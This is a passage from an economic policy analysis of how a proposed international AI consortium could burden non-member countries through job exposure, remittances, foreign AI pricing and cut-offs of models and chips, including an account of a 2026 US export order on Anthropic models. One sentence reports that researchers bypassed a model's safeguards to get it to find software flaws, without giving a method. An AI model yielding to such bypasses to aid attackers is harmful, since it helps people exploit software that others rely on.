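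n<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub> e<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub>

Here c<sub>ij</sub> is the number of people in country i who work in occupation j, and e<sub>j</sub> is that occupation's exposure. In an invented example, clerks have an exposure of 0.50 and farmers 0.15. A country whose workers are 60% clerks and 40% farmers scores 0.36, while one with 14% clerks and 86% farmers scores 0.20.

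The real occupation scores come from the ILO. Its researchers asked 1,640 workers to judge how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks from a Polish list of almost 30,000. After experts reviewed the answers, the researchers used them to train a model that scored the remaining tasks. Murugan and colleagues combined the results with employment figures for 40 broad occupation groups to score each country. Luxembourg scores highest at 0.37 and Burundi lowest at 0.14. The share of white-collar workers accounts for 91% of the variation in scores between countries. That share is 61% in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

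In dollars the contrast is even greater. Adjusted for local prices, white-collar workers earn an average of $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India. If AI took the same fraction of white-collar pay in both countries, the loss per Indian worker, averaged over the whole workforce, would be only about 5% of the loss per American worker. Weighting the losses by income, using the formula Prest and colleagues studied, raises that figure to about 40%. On this reasoning, members would bear the heaviest losses and would have good reason to be careful.

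But Murugan and colleagues stress that exposure is different from job loss. An accountant who saves half her time with AI might lose her job, or she might serve twice as many clients. They also assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, although a software engineer in New Delhi may do different work from one in San Francisco. Their broad occupational groups put lawyers together with musicians, and they leave out China and Canada for lack of data. Their exposure scores predict how much people in each country use AI, but national income and the share of white-collar jobs predict it about as well without them.

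A clerk in Manila has the same score whether she works for a local bank or does outsourced work for an American one. Slow adoption of AI in the Philippines may protect her job for years if the bank is local, but if it is American, the risk to her job depends on how fast American companies adopt AI. Manila Bulletin (2025) reported a World Bank finding that the Philippines faces a higher risk of displacement than its income would suggest, with more than 40% of its jobs made up of routine tasks that machines could take over.

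Exposure also doesn't measure who can compensate the losers. If a company in Ohio saves money through automation, Congress could tax the savings to compensate American staff, but the Philippine government can't tax them. Compensation at home wouldn't reduce the total loss to members, because other members would pay for it, but it would reduce political resistance to automation. Filipino workers would then lose an indirect protection, because American voters' fear for their own jobs gives a consortium a reason to go slowly.

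Job losses from AI are also hard to find in the United States so far. Punongbayan cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment. An August Stanford study of payroll records, however, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers, mostly because of weaker hiring. The study presents this result as descriptive and doesn't claim that AI caused it.

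### Money that migrants send home

Countries with little office work can still depend on richer economies through remittances, the money that migrants send to their families. Murugan and colleagues argue that if AI reduces incomes in the country where migrants work, their home country becomes poorer too. They therefore adjusted each country's exposure score to include the exposure of the countries its remittances come from. This raised the measured exposure of 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10% of gross domestic product (GDP).

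Tajikistan is the clearest case, with remittances equal to 47.9% of GDP in 2024. About 79% of them come from Russia, based on the 2021 distribution. Tajikistan's own exposure score is low, at 0.222, but Russia's is 0.298. Including remittances raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300, level with a country three quarters of the way up the ranking.

In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, remittances make up about a quarter of GDP, and more than 80% of the money comes from the United States. If remittances from the United States fell by 5%, each country would lose about 1% of its GDP. The same fall in remittances from Russia would cost Tajikistan almost 2%. The Central American case is the relevant one here, because Russia would probably be outside the consortium too.

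The adjusted scores probably exaggerate the danger, because they use the average exposure of the country where migrants live, and many migrants do jobs that are less exposed than average. Many Tajiks in Russia work on building sites, and many Central Americans in the United States build, clean, cook or pick crops. AI can do little of that work until robots improve. The migrants could still suffer indirectly if office workers who lost their jobs spent less on restaurants and renovations or competed with them for manual work. The scores also rely on World Bank estimates of who sends money where, which divide each country's total according to where its migrants live.

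### What burden ratio the evidence supports

The Philippines, with about 117 million people, earns $40 billion a year from outsourcing. The United States has about 2.8 million customer-service representatives, who together earn about $96 billion a year at $2,866 a month each. The table roughly compares the yearly loss per resident in the two countries if AI removed different shares of these sums. The ratio between the losses depends on the share removed in each country.

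| Share lost | Loss per Filipino | Loss per American | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in the Philippines, 20% in the US | $17 | $55 | 0.3 |
| 10% in both | $34 | $28 | 1.2 |
| 20% in the Philippines, 5% in the US | $68 | $14 | 5 |

The calculation leaves out gains on both sides. It also overstates the Philippine loss by comparing one industry's revenue with another's wages, since not all of the revenue becomes income in the Philippines. Weighting by income, with $1,100 a month as typical Philippine pay, would make each ratio almost four times larger.

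The present evidence fits the first row best. Call-centre employment has started to fall in rich countries, but the Philippines was still adding jobs in 2025, so its ratio in plain dollars is probably below 1 today and may be close to zero. The ratio for all non-members together would be lower still, because most countries sell few such services. If India and the Philippines each lost a tenth of their sales, the loss would average about $3.50 per person outside Forethought's nine founders. That is an eighth of the American loss in the second row, and the fraction would be smaller if the American figure included programmers.

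Lost service work is therefore not yet an exported harm in general, though it could become one for a few countries. The ratio for the Philippines would rise if AI became cheap enough to replace agents who earn $1,000 a month, or if consortium members passed laws to protect their own call centres. An early sign would be headcount falling faster in Manila than in the United States. IBPAP expects 1.96 million workers for 2026, so a count below 1.9 million would be a marked change. For India, graduate hiring would be a better indicator than the headcount of four companies.

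A consortium would be responsible only for the part of the loss that its own decisions caused. Without one, companies racing one another would still sell AI to the bank in Ohio, perhaps sooner and at a lower price. A consortium that delayed the release of capable agents, or charged more for them, would give workers in Manila and Bengaluru more time to adapt than a race would. If it released them quickly and cheaply, it could harm those workers as much as a race would, and under Forethought's voting rules neither India nor the Philippines could stop it.

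## Income that moves abroad when work is done by foreign AI

AI can also lower a country's income by replacing work that people do for customers at home. Suppose a Brazilian accounting firm replaces its bookkeepers, who earn a total of $100,000 a year, with an AI agent that an American company supplies for $60,000 a year. The firm's productivity rises because it serves the same clients with fewer paid hours, and it can keep the $40,000 it saves or pass it on in lower fees. But $60,000 that used to be Brazilian wages now goes to the United States. Brazil as a whole gains only if the former bookkeepers find other work that pays them a total of more than $60,000 a year.

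A firm adopting AI has no reason to consider the fall in other people's wages or the money that leaves the country, and *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) points out that firms ignore both. The money is income for the supplier's country, so the loss could have a very high burden ratio. Almost all the evidence comes from economic models, which can show when such a loss would occur but not how large it is today.

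### When a country's exports lose value

The model of a resource exporter described earlier has a counterpart for countries that sell cheap labour. In this version, Korinek and Stiglitz have a poor country export simple labour-intensive goods, such as textiles. Rich countries combine them with capital, K, to produce world output, Y:

Y = K<sup>α</sup> L<sup>1−α</sup>

Here L is the world's supply of unskilled labour, and capital includes machines, software and skills. Capital earns the share α of output and labour earns the rest. A labour-saving technology raises α, so labour gets a smaller share of a larger output.

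Workers may gain or lose, depending on how plentiful capital is. Suppose α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the world has two units of capital per unit of labour, output rises by 7% and labour's earnings fall by 11%. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, output rises by 26% and labour's earnings rise by 5%. In both cases, the income of a country that owns no capital and sells only labour changes by the same percentage as labour's earnings.

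Such a loss may be temporary. More productive capital encourages investment, which raises wages again, and in the simplest version of the model workers end up better off. But if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, the owners of that resource may collect the gains and workers can lose permanently.

Profits may also gather in a few places. AI software is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy, so one company can serve a huge market. Having many users also gives a company data to improve its product, which makes it harder for newcomers to compete. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that this could produce "superstar countries" that take most of the profit from AI. Poor countries could once learn from free, publicly funded research, and they would find it harder to catch up if companies kept the important knowledge to themselves.

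The evidence on profits is mixed so far. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds that industries with more concentrated AI innovation also have more concentrated sales, and that AI patenting is associated with faster growth in markups, the gap between prices and costs. These are correlations, and it found no significant rise in market power among companies that merely use older, non-generative AI. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stays in that group for only a few months. Buyers everywhere benefit from that competition, even if most of the profits go to American and Chinese companies.

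### Why machines and investment go to rich countries

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models a rich and a poor region that differ only in general productivity, which makes income per person fifteen times higher in the rich one. Both regions use labour, ordinary capital and "robots", meaning any machine or software that can replace workers. The paper then doubles the robots' productivity in both regions.

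The outcome depends on how easily robots replace people, which the model measures with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ:

robots per worker (rich ÷ poor) = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)<sup>σ</sup>

If wages are ten times higher in the rich region, it has ten times as many robots per worker when σ, the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers, is 1, and a thousand times as many when σ is 3. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that costs $50,000 a year. An employer saves $15,000 by using it to replace a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but loses $48,000 by using it to replace a worker paid $2,000 in Lilongwe. When robots improve, output grows by the same percentage in both regions if σ is 1. If σ is 3, the rich region gains more because it already uses many more robots. Its output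 grows by about 39%, and the poor region's grows by much less.

Better robots can make the poor region poorer for a time, because they make investment in the rich region so profitable that savers in the poor region lend their money there. With σ at 3, the poor region's capital stock shrinks for a long time and its output falls. The region later recovers some of the loss as interest on the loans, and its consumption eventually exceeds its output. A ban on lending abroad would prevent most of the slump, but also nearly all of the long-run gain in consumption.

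A poor region's output can fall permanently when robots replace only unskilled workers. Alonso and colleagues assumed that 30% of workers are skilled in the rich region and 2% in the poor one, so the poor region specialises in goods that need unskilled labour. Better robots make those goods cheaper, which worsens the poor region's terms of trade. If robots are close substitutes for unskilled workers, the fall in price can outweigh the benefit of using better robots.

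Some evidence suggests that σ is above 1. Alonso and colleagues found that, across 43 countries in 2010, those with 1% higher wages had about 1.65% more robots per manufacturing worker. But other differences between rich and poor countries could explain part of this pattern, and the data cover industrial robots, while today's AI mostly does office work. Alonso and colleagues note in a footnote that the terms-of-trade effect would reverse if machines replaced skilled workers instead.

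### What a country must sell to pay for foreign AI

The accounting firm at the start of this section is the closest example to the case in *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026). The paper models a small country with three kinds of business. Tradable businesses sell goods or services at a world price. Local services, such as accounting for local clients, can hand some of their tasks to AI agents. The remaining local work, such as personal care, needs people. Companies buy foreign AI agents whenever they cost less than employees.

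Displaced workers look for other jobs, which pushes wages down until they reach a floor. The floor is the lowest pay for which people will still take a job, given any benefits they would lose and the other uses they have for their time. Once wages are at the floor, further displacement reduces the number of paid hours instead. Domestic spending is then

E = (1 − μ<sub>T</sub>) Y<sub>T</sub> / (γ<sub>T</sub> + γ<sub>N</sub> μ<sub>N</sub>)

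E is the country's total spending on final goods and services before consumption tax, which in this model equals its income. Y<sub>T</sub> is the total output of tradable businesses, including what they sell at home. μ<sub>T</sub> and μ<sub>N</sub> are the shares of revenue that tradable businesses and local services pay to foreign AI suppliers. γ<sub>T</sub> and γ<sub>N</sub> are the shares of household spending that go to tradables and to local services.

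The formula follows from the assumption that the country doesn't borrow abroad. Its tradable output must cover the tradables its people buy and its payments to foreign AI suppliers. In a hypothetical case, households spend 30% of their money on tradables (γ<sub>T</sub> = 0.3) and 40% on local services (γ<sub>N</sub> = 0.4). Tradable businesses use no foreign AI (μ<sub>T</sub> = 0). Local services start paying a tenth of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers, so μ<sub>N</sub> rises from 0 to 0.1.

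| | Before | After, same tradable output | After, spending restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradable output | $30.0 billion | $30.0 billion | $34.0 billion |
| Tradables bought by households | $30.0 billion | $26.5 billion | $30.0 billion |
| Payments to foreign AI suppliers | $0 | $3.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Total domestic spending | $100.0 billion | $88.2 billion | $100.0 billion |

Spending falls by about 12%, or $11.8 billion, although only $3.5 billion goes abroad. To pay the foreign suppliers, the country must sell $3.5 billion of tradables that its own people used to buy. Tradables make up only 30 cents of each dollar that households cut, so they have to cut $11.8 billion in total. The other 70 cents comes out of the earnings of local businesses and their workers. Spending would return to its original level only if tradable output grew by about 13% and the extra $4 billion was exported.

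This result depends on the wage floor. If wages could keep falling, exporters would have lower costs, so they would expand and hire some of the displaced workers. Under full employment, replacing people with cheaper AI agents raises the country's real output, though pay may fall. Nobody knows which case applies to a given country, because unemployment has many causes and the figures don't show whether wages have reached the floor.

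Exporters that use AI agents also send money abroad, but their costs fall and they can sell more. Levy Yeyati took spending and income shares from Brazilian and Mexican accounts for 2014. Based on those shares, tradable output would have to grow by 31% in Brazil and 16% in Mexico to keep income from falling if AI agents did a quarter of the tasks in both local services and tradables. The model's supply equation implies that Brazilian exporters would expand that much if AI agents cost less than about 46% of what people cost. In Mexico, AI agents would have to cost less than about 9% of what people cost, because the accounts suggest that exporters there respond weakly to lower costs. Levy Yeyati doubts that exporters in the two countries really differ this way, and Mexico's prospects look much better with an estimate from American manufacturing, where the response is stronger.

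### How much of the saving the supplier keeps

The price of an AI agent depends on how the buyer and the supplier split the saving. Leaving out taxes, the model sets it at

price = ζ × cost of human work + (1 − ζ) × supplier's cost

where ζ, the supplier's bargaining share, lies between 0 and 1. If a task costs $10 when a person does it and $1 for the supplier to perform, there is $9 to split. With ζ at one third the supplier keeps $3, and the price is $4.

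When wages are at the floor and suppliers' costs are unchanged, wider use of AI agents in local services always lowers a country's income in current prices. Part of that fall can reflect cheaper services, so Levy Yeyati also calculates domestic value added at constant prices, which removes the effect of price changes. In Brazil, wider use in local services raises this measure only if AI agents cost the buyer less than about 15% of what people cost. Under the pricing formula, a supplier with a bargaining share above 15% never charges that little, even if its own costs fall. For tradable goods and services, the threshold is about 66%, because exporters can expand and earn the foreign currency to pay for AI. In Mexico, the thresholds are 17% for local services and 45% for tradables.

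Levy Yeyati proves that in this model the threshold is always lower for local services than for the other kind of business, whatever a country's accounts look like. The exact thresholds are less certain. They apply only at the wage floor and to a small increase from a starting point without AI, and they rest on accounts from 2014. Sorting industries in other reasonable ways, or using accounts from 2010, gives local-service thresholds from 0.14 to 0.28 across the two countries.

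The thresholds also can't show whether Brazil is losing money, because nobody has observed ζ. Measuring it would require knowing the price of a completed task, the supplier's cost, and the cost of human work. Levy Yeyati cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. People would charge vastly more than seven cents to write a million tokens, which is the length of several long books. This suggests that suppliers of older models keep very little of the saving on simple writing tasks. The evidence is much weaker for complete jobs, where companies also pay to check the results and fit AI into their work.

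Buyers' bargaining position can weaken over time. People lose skills they don't use, and a country that has stopped training bookkeepers would find it expensive to return to human bookkeeping. If the cost of human bookkeeping in the example rose from $10 to $15, the supplier could raise its price from $4 to about $5.67 when the contract was renewed. Each firm ignores this risk because its own decision hardly affects the national supply of bookkeepers. A rival supplier would remove most of the danger. If it offered the same work for $2, including the cost of switching, the first supplier could charge no more than that.

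### One supplier in place of several

None of these models includes a consortium, so its effect on prices must be inferred. If frontier training were banned outside the joint project, as in Forethought's plan, buyers would have no other AI supplier for work that only a frontier model can do, and their best alternative would again be human labour. In the same example, competition might push the price close to the supplier's cost of $1, while a single supplier that kept half of the saving would charge $5.50. The consortium's decisions would cause the extra $4.50, since an uncoordinated race would also have replaced the workers but left AI cheaper.

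Athey and Scott Morton analyse a foreign AI monopolist that can charge both for each use and for access. They find that it usually does both, and that if a government caps one charge, the monopolist raises the other. The importing country can end up worse off than it was without AI. Some displaced workers see their wages fall when cheap AI arrives, and if the supplier later raises its price, they pay more for goods and services without getting their old jobs back.

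Open-weight models that people had already downloaded would still limit a consortium's bargaining power by capping the price of any work those models could do, though they lag behind the frontier. Members might also choose to charge less than they could. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) argue that a socially minded AI company with market power should, except perhaps in the very short run, price closer to the cost of supply so that more people can use its product. A group of governments could adopt that policy more easily than a private company, but they would be giving up income from abroad to benefit people who are not their citizens.

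Membership alone wouldn't protect a country from paying too much. The United States would own just over half of Forethought's project, so most of the profit on sales to members such as Japan or Germany would leave those countries. They would have reason to vote for low prices, but the United States could set prices alone if pricing counted as an ordinary decision. The burden ratio between the United States and everyone else might then be higher than the ratio between members and non-members.

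### How cheap AI could help poorer countries

A country whose income falls can still consume more if services become cheap enough. In the invented case above, suppose that half of local businesses' revenue pays for work and the rest goes to the owners of premises and other fixed assets. AI agents would then be doing a fifth of the tasks in local services. If they cost half as much as people, real consumption falls by about 5%. If they cost a tenth as much, it rises by about 1%, even though income is still 12% lower. In Athey and Scott Morton's simplest model, by contrast, countries can trade everything at fixed world prices, and cheaper imported AI raises the buying country's income, although some of its workers lose.

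AI may also make workers more valuable instead of replacing them. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a 1% fall in the price of imported AI in a typical Latin American economy. Formal jobs, wages and output all grow if AI complements employees. If it replaces them, more people end up in informal work, without contracts or social protection. The paper cites a 2024 estimate by the ILO and the World Bank that 2% to 5% of jobs in the region faced a serious risk of automation, while 8% to 14% could become more productive. That estimate supports the more optimistic outcome, but it was made when AI could do much less without supervision.

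Poorer countries also have much of what AI can't supply. Most of the world's workers, many of its mines and much of its farmland are outside Forethought's nine founding states. If office work becomes cheap, minerals, land and manual labour could become more valuable by comparison. Korinek and Stiglitz's model supports this for resource exporters. When capital replaces labour without reducing the need for raw materials, output grows and the owners of those materials earn more.

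Other assets that AI depends on are concentrated in rich countries. Coefficient Giving lists reliable electricity, internet connections, skilled managers and existing factories. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, stress a country's capacity to learn and adapt. They recommend making AI cheaper to learn and use instead of focusing only on access. Cheap AI would therefore help a country with good power supplies and many trained people more than one without them.

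Delays in adopting AI could make the income gap between countries enormous even if every country gained. In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, automation reaches poorer countries ten years later than rich ones. After 25 years, poorer countries' average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay, though still higher than it would have been without AI. The scenario assumes that robots learn to do nearly all physical work and that growth under full automation reaches 18% a year. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the results would change a lot if AI automated only office work, because poorer countries could then specialise in physical work and export the products.

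Trade theory gives another reason why automating office work might narrow the gap. In the Heckscher–Ohlin model, a standard account of trade, countries export goods made with the resources they have in abundance, and trade evens out pay for the same kind of work across countries. Rich countries have higher average pay because more of their workers are skilled. If AI could do unlimited skilled work, skilled pay would fall everywhere and manual work would become relatively scarce.

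| Invented figures, per worker | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled pay | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Manual pay | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Average pay in the rich country (60% skilled) | $28,000 | $17,200 |
| Average pay in the poor country (10% skilled) | $13,000 | $13,700 |
| AI profits in the rich country | $0 | $15,000 |
| Average income in the rich country | $28,000 | $32,200 |

Average pay in the rich country falls from 2.2 times the poor country's to 1.3 times. But with AI profits included, the rich country's average income is 2.4 times the poor country's, a wider gap than before. The poor country is still $700 per worker better off, so by the definition used here it is not harmed compared with a world without AI.

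The $15,000 in profits depends on how much competition the suppliers face. If many companies sold equally good AI, its price would fall towards the cost of running it, and customers in both countries would save most of that money. A consortium that stopped such competition and charged as much as buyers would pay would keep the money for its shareholders.

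## Withholding AI models and chips from other states

A government that controls the supply of an AI model can let the supplier charge a high price or stop sales. How much a cut-off hurts depends largely on what the buyer has already built on the model.

Suppose a health ministry runs its prescription and appointment systems on a foreign model. Programmers write software around it, doctors learn to check its output, and the old systems fall out of use. To change models, the ministry would have to rewrite software, repeat safety tests and retrain staff. If the supplier's government cuts access for T months, and switching takes a shorter time of k months, the ministry's loss is

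loss = kV + S + (T − k)(V − A)

Here V is the monthly value of the service with the foreign model, A is its monthly value with the best replacement, and S is the one-off cost of switching. In a hypothetical example, V is $10 million, A is $8 million, S is $6 million and switching takes three months. If the cut-off lasts less than three months, the ministry waits and loses $10 million a month until access returns.

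| Length of cut-off (invented figures) | No replacement ready | Replacement already tested |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | $6 million | $1 million |
| One year | $54 million | $24 million |

A ministry that expected to lose $54 million would be better off accepting any demand that cost it less. The supplier's government could therefore get its way just by making a threat the ministry believed. Carrying out the threat would at first cost the supplier's side only the profit on the contract. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this power the chokepoint effect. Whoever controls a hub that others depend on, such as the SWIFT system for messages between banks, can cut off chosen users. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies the idea to AI chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia.

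Besides wanting bargaining power, a government may withhold AI models because it believes that advanced AI gives a decisive military advantage. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that such a government has reason to keep its best models even from neutral countries, because a rival could get at them there.

### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States cut foreigners off within hours from two frontier models made by Anthropic, an American company. Since April Anthropic had been sharing an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with about 50 organisations for cyber defence. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Canada's government gained access that month, according to Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026), and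 Anthropic was preparing to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. On 12 June the US government sent the company an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

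The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests are right, attackers could use other models for most of what the order denied them.

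On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. The same day OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had requested the limit and that such a process should not become permanent. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official insisted that companies need no permission to release a model. But a rival had just lost two models to an export order, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to a request.

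The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July.

| Model | Who went without | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All users, including Americans | 12 June to 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Selected American organisations | 12 to 26 June |
| Mythos 5 | Foreign partners | 12 June until at least 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside a small group of partners | 26 June to 9 July |

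The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that ENISA lost access to that model, while two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, confirmed they still had it.

### Who bore the cost

Americans lost Fable 5 for the same 19 days as everyone else. In theory, the order let American citizens keep using the model, but the Council on Foreign Relations called it a blanket ban in practice. In an open letter quoted by the law firm Steptoe, American security specialists led by Alex Stamos said the controls had taken the best models away from defenders.

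For Fable 5, the burden ratio between people outside and inside the United States was probably below 1, because people in most countries use AI less than Americans do. For Mythos 5, the ratio was about 1.3 per organisation if each lost the same amount per day, because selected American organisations waited 14 days to get it back and foreign partners waited at least 18.

These low ratios are weak evidence about future cut-offs. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. If it could have, nearly all the direct harm would have fallen on foreigners. Companies can already block users by location. For example, Heise reports that the American bank JPMorgan Chase cut off its staff in Hong Kong from Anthropic's models. After June, AI companies also have a commercial reason to build better checks, which would let them keep their American customers if another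 such order were issued.

The total loss was also small compared with what a cut-off could cause after longer dependence. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short a time for a hospital or a bank to rebuild its services around it. Most users could go back to the model they had used the week before. In the formula's terms, they lost V − A for 19 days, and many had no switching cost. The episode shows how fast a government can cut access, but it is weak evidence of how much damage a cut-off would do after several years of reliance.

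It is doubtful that Washington meant to pressure its allies. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the episode was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic than with foreign users. Both readings are plausible, since the order covered Americans' foreign colleagues as well as foreign governments. But buyers need to know whether access will last, and an accidental cut-off disrupts them as much as a deliberate one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that the United States has no clear public process for restricting access to a private company's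 model.

### How allies reacted

Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU opened talks with the White House. Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. At the G7 summit, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a gap between countries with and without access.

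Other politicians wanted to depend less on the United States. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Several French politicians also argued for more European AI. The EU relies on foreign suppliers for over 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing, so reducing this dependence would take many years. The planned European Future AI Lab also aims to reduce it.

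If customers do leave, the supplier's country will eventually bear part of the harm. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to rely less on American AI later. That prospect gives Washington some reason for restraint, though less when customers have no alternative supplier.

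### Restrictions on chips

Governments can also withhold the chips that other countries need to train and run their own models. This takes effect more slowly than cutting off access to a model, because a country keeps the chips it already has. But it can't easily add more, and its equipment falls further behind each year.

American policy on chip exports to China has changed direction several times. In 2025 the United States required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision, as Brookings recounts. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain advanced chips and began judging applications case by case, under strict conditions described in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Since 2023, companies headquartered in China have also needed a licence to receive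 such chips at their sites in other countries.

These rules left a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent time on American chips in someone else's data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments.

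The same rule requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the bureau fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report sales to them. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Brazil without one. The five countries have about 615 million people, and none of them is a founder in Forethought's plan. The bureau can still grant licences, and it is too early to know how many applications it will refuse.

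Chip controls can also weaken the alternatives that other countries rely on. Brookings notes that open-weight models from China are close to the frontier, cheap to obtain and important in many markets. If their makers lose computing power, they will probably release new models more slowly, and users in Nairobi and Jakarta will have to use older ones.

### When a cut-off does the most damage

In the formula above, a prepared buyer loses V − A, the advantage of the best model over the best substitute, in each month of a long cut-off. Winter-Levy and two co-authors (2026) call a similar gap the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. They combine this premium with the speed of AI progress to produce four scenarios.

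| | Small gap between the best and cheap models | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Withholding AI models and chips does little harm to a country when the gap between the best models and freely downloadable ones is small. The country can download a model nearly as good as the one it lost, and its success depends more on how well it uses AI than on whose AI it uses. If the gap is large and progress is slow, losing access hurts the country, but it has some time to find another supplier or build up its own industry.

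In Chokepoint World, the dangerous case, one company or a few companies build systems that others can't easily copy, because results depend on huge amounts of compute. The leading companies also learn to prevent distillation, the practice of training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and Winter-Levy and colleagues expect it to have the incentive and the capacity to restrict access. They also expect sharp limits on public access to the most powerful systems. If those limits applied in the United States too, some of the harm would fall on ordinary Americans, while their government and selected companies could still use the models.

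A given delay does more harm when AI is progressing quickly. A model that is six months old may be nearly as good as a new one if little has changed in that time, but a poor substitute if the new model can do whole jobs that the old one couldn't.

Open-weight models are currently fairly close behind the best models. By one estimate from December 2026, they lag by about three months overall. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

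So for most office work, a country cut off from American models today would fall back by months, not years. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points to the same protection during the June episode, when Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did. This protection is weakest for models with unusual cyber or military abilities, which governments are most likely to withhold. The lag of months also excludes models that the leading companies have built but not released.

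An open-weight model is useful only to someone with the compute to run it. A research group can run a small model on a few chips, but a national health service would need a data centre or a cloud contract. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A country without its own data centres or a willing cloud supplier could download an open-weight model but could not offer it to many people. Restrictions on chips and models therefore reinforce each other.

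### What a ban on outside training would add

The United States can now withhold American models, but companies in China and France still train others. A consortium that stopped frontier training elsewhere would gradually remove those substitutes. If the best open-weight model were three months behind the consortium's best when the ban started, outside training then ended completely, and the consortium kept its earlier pace, the gap would be 27 months after two years. In practice it would probably grow more slowly, because outsiders could still use better methods to improve models below Forethought's training limit.

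China's position would matter most. If it stayed outside and continued to train and publish frontier models, countries such as Brazil or Kenya could use them. If it joined the consortium, or accepted the training limit in exchange for access, other countries would lose their main alternative to American AI. An agreement that reduced the danger of a race between the United States and China could therefore leave other countries more dependent.

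Formal rules could also protect outsiders. In June, one letter from the Commerce Department was enough to cut off the whole world. Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States could not declare on its own that a non-member was no longer in good standing. This would limit American power more than it is limited today, if the United States kept to the treaty when it thought its security was at stake. But with 52% of the votes, it could by itself prevent a country from regaining good standing.

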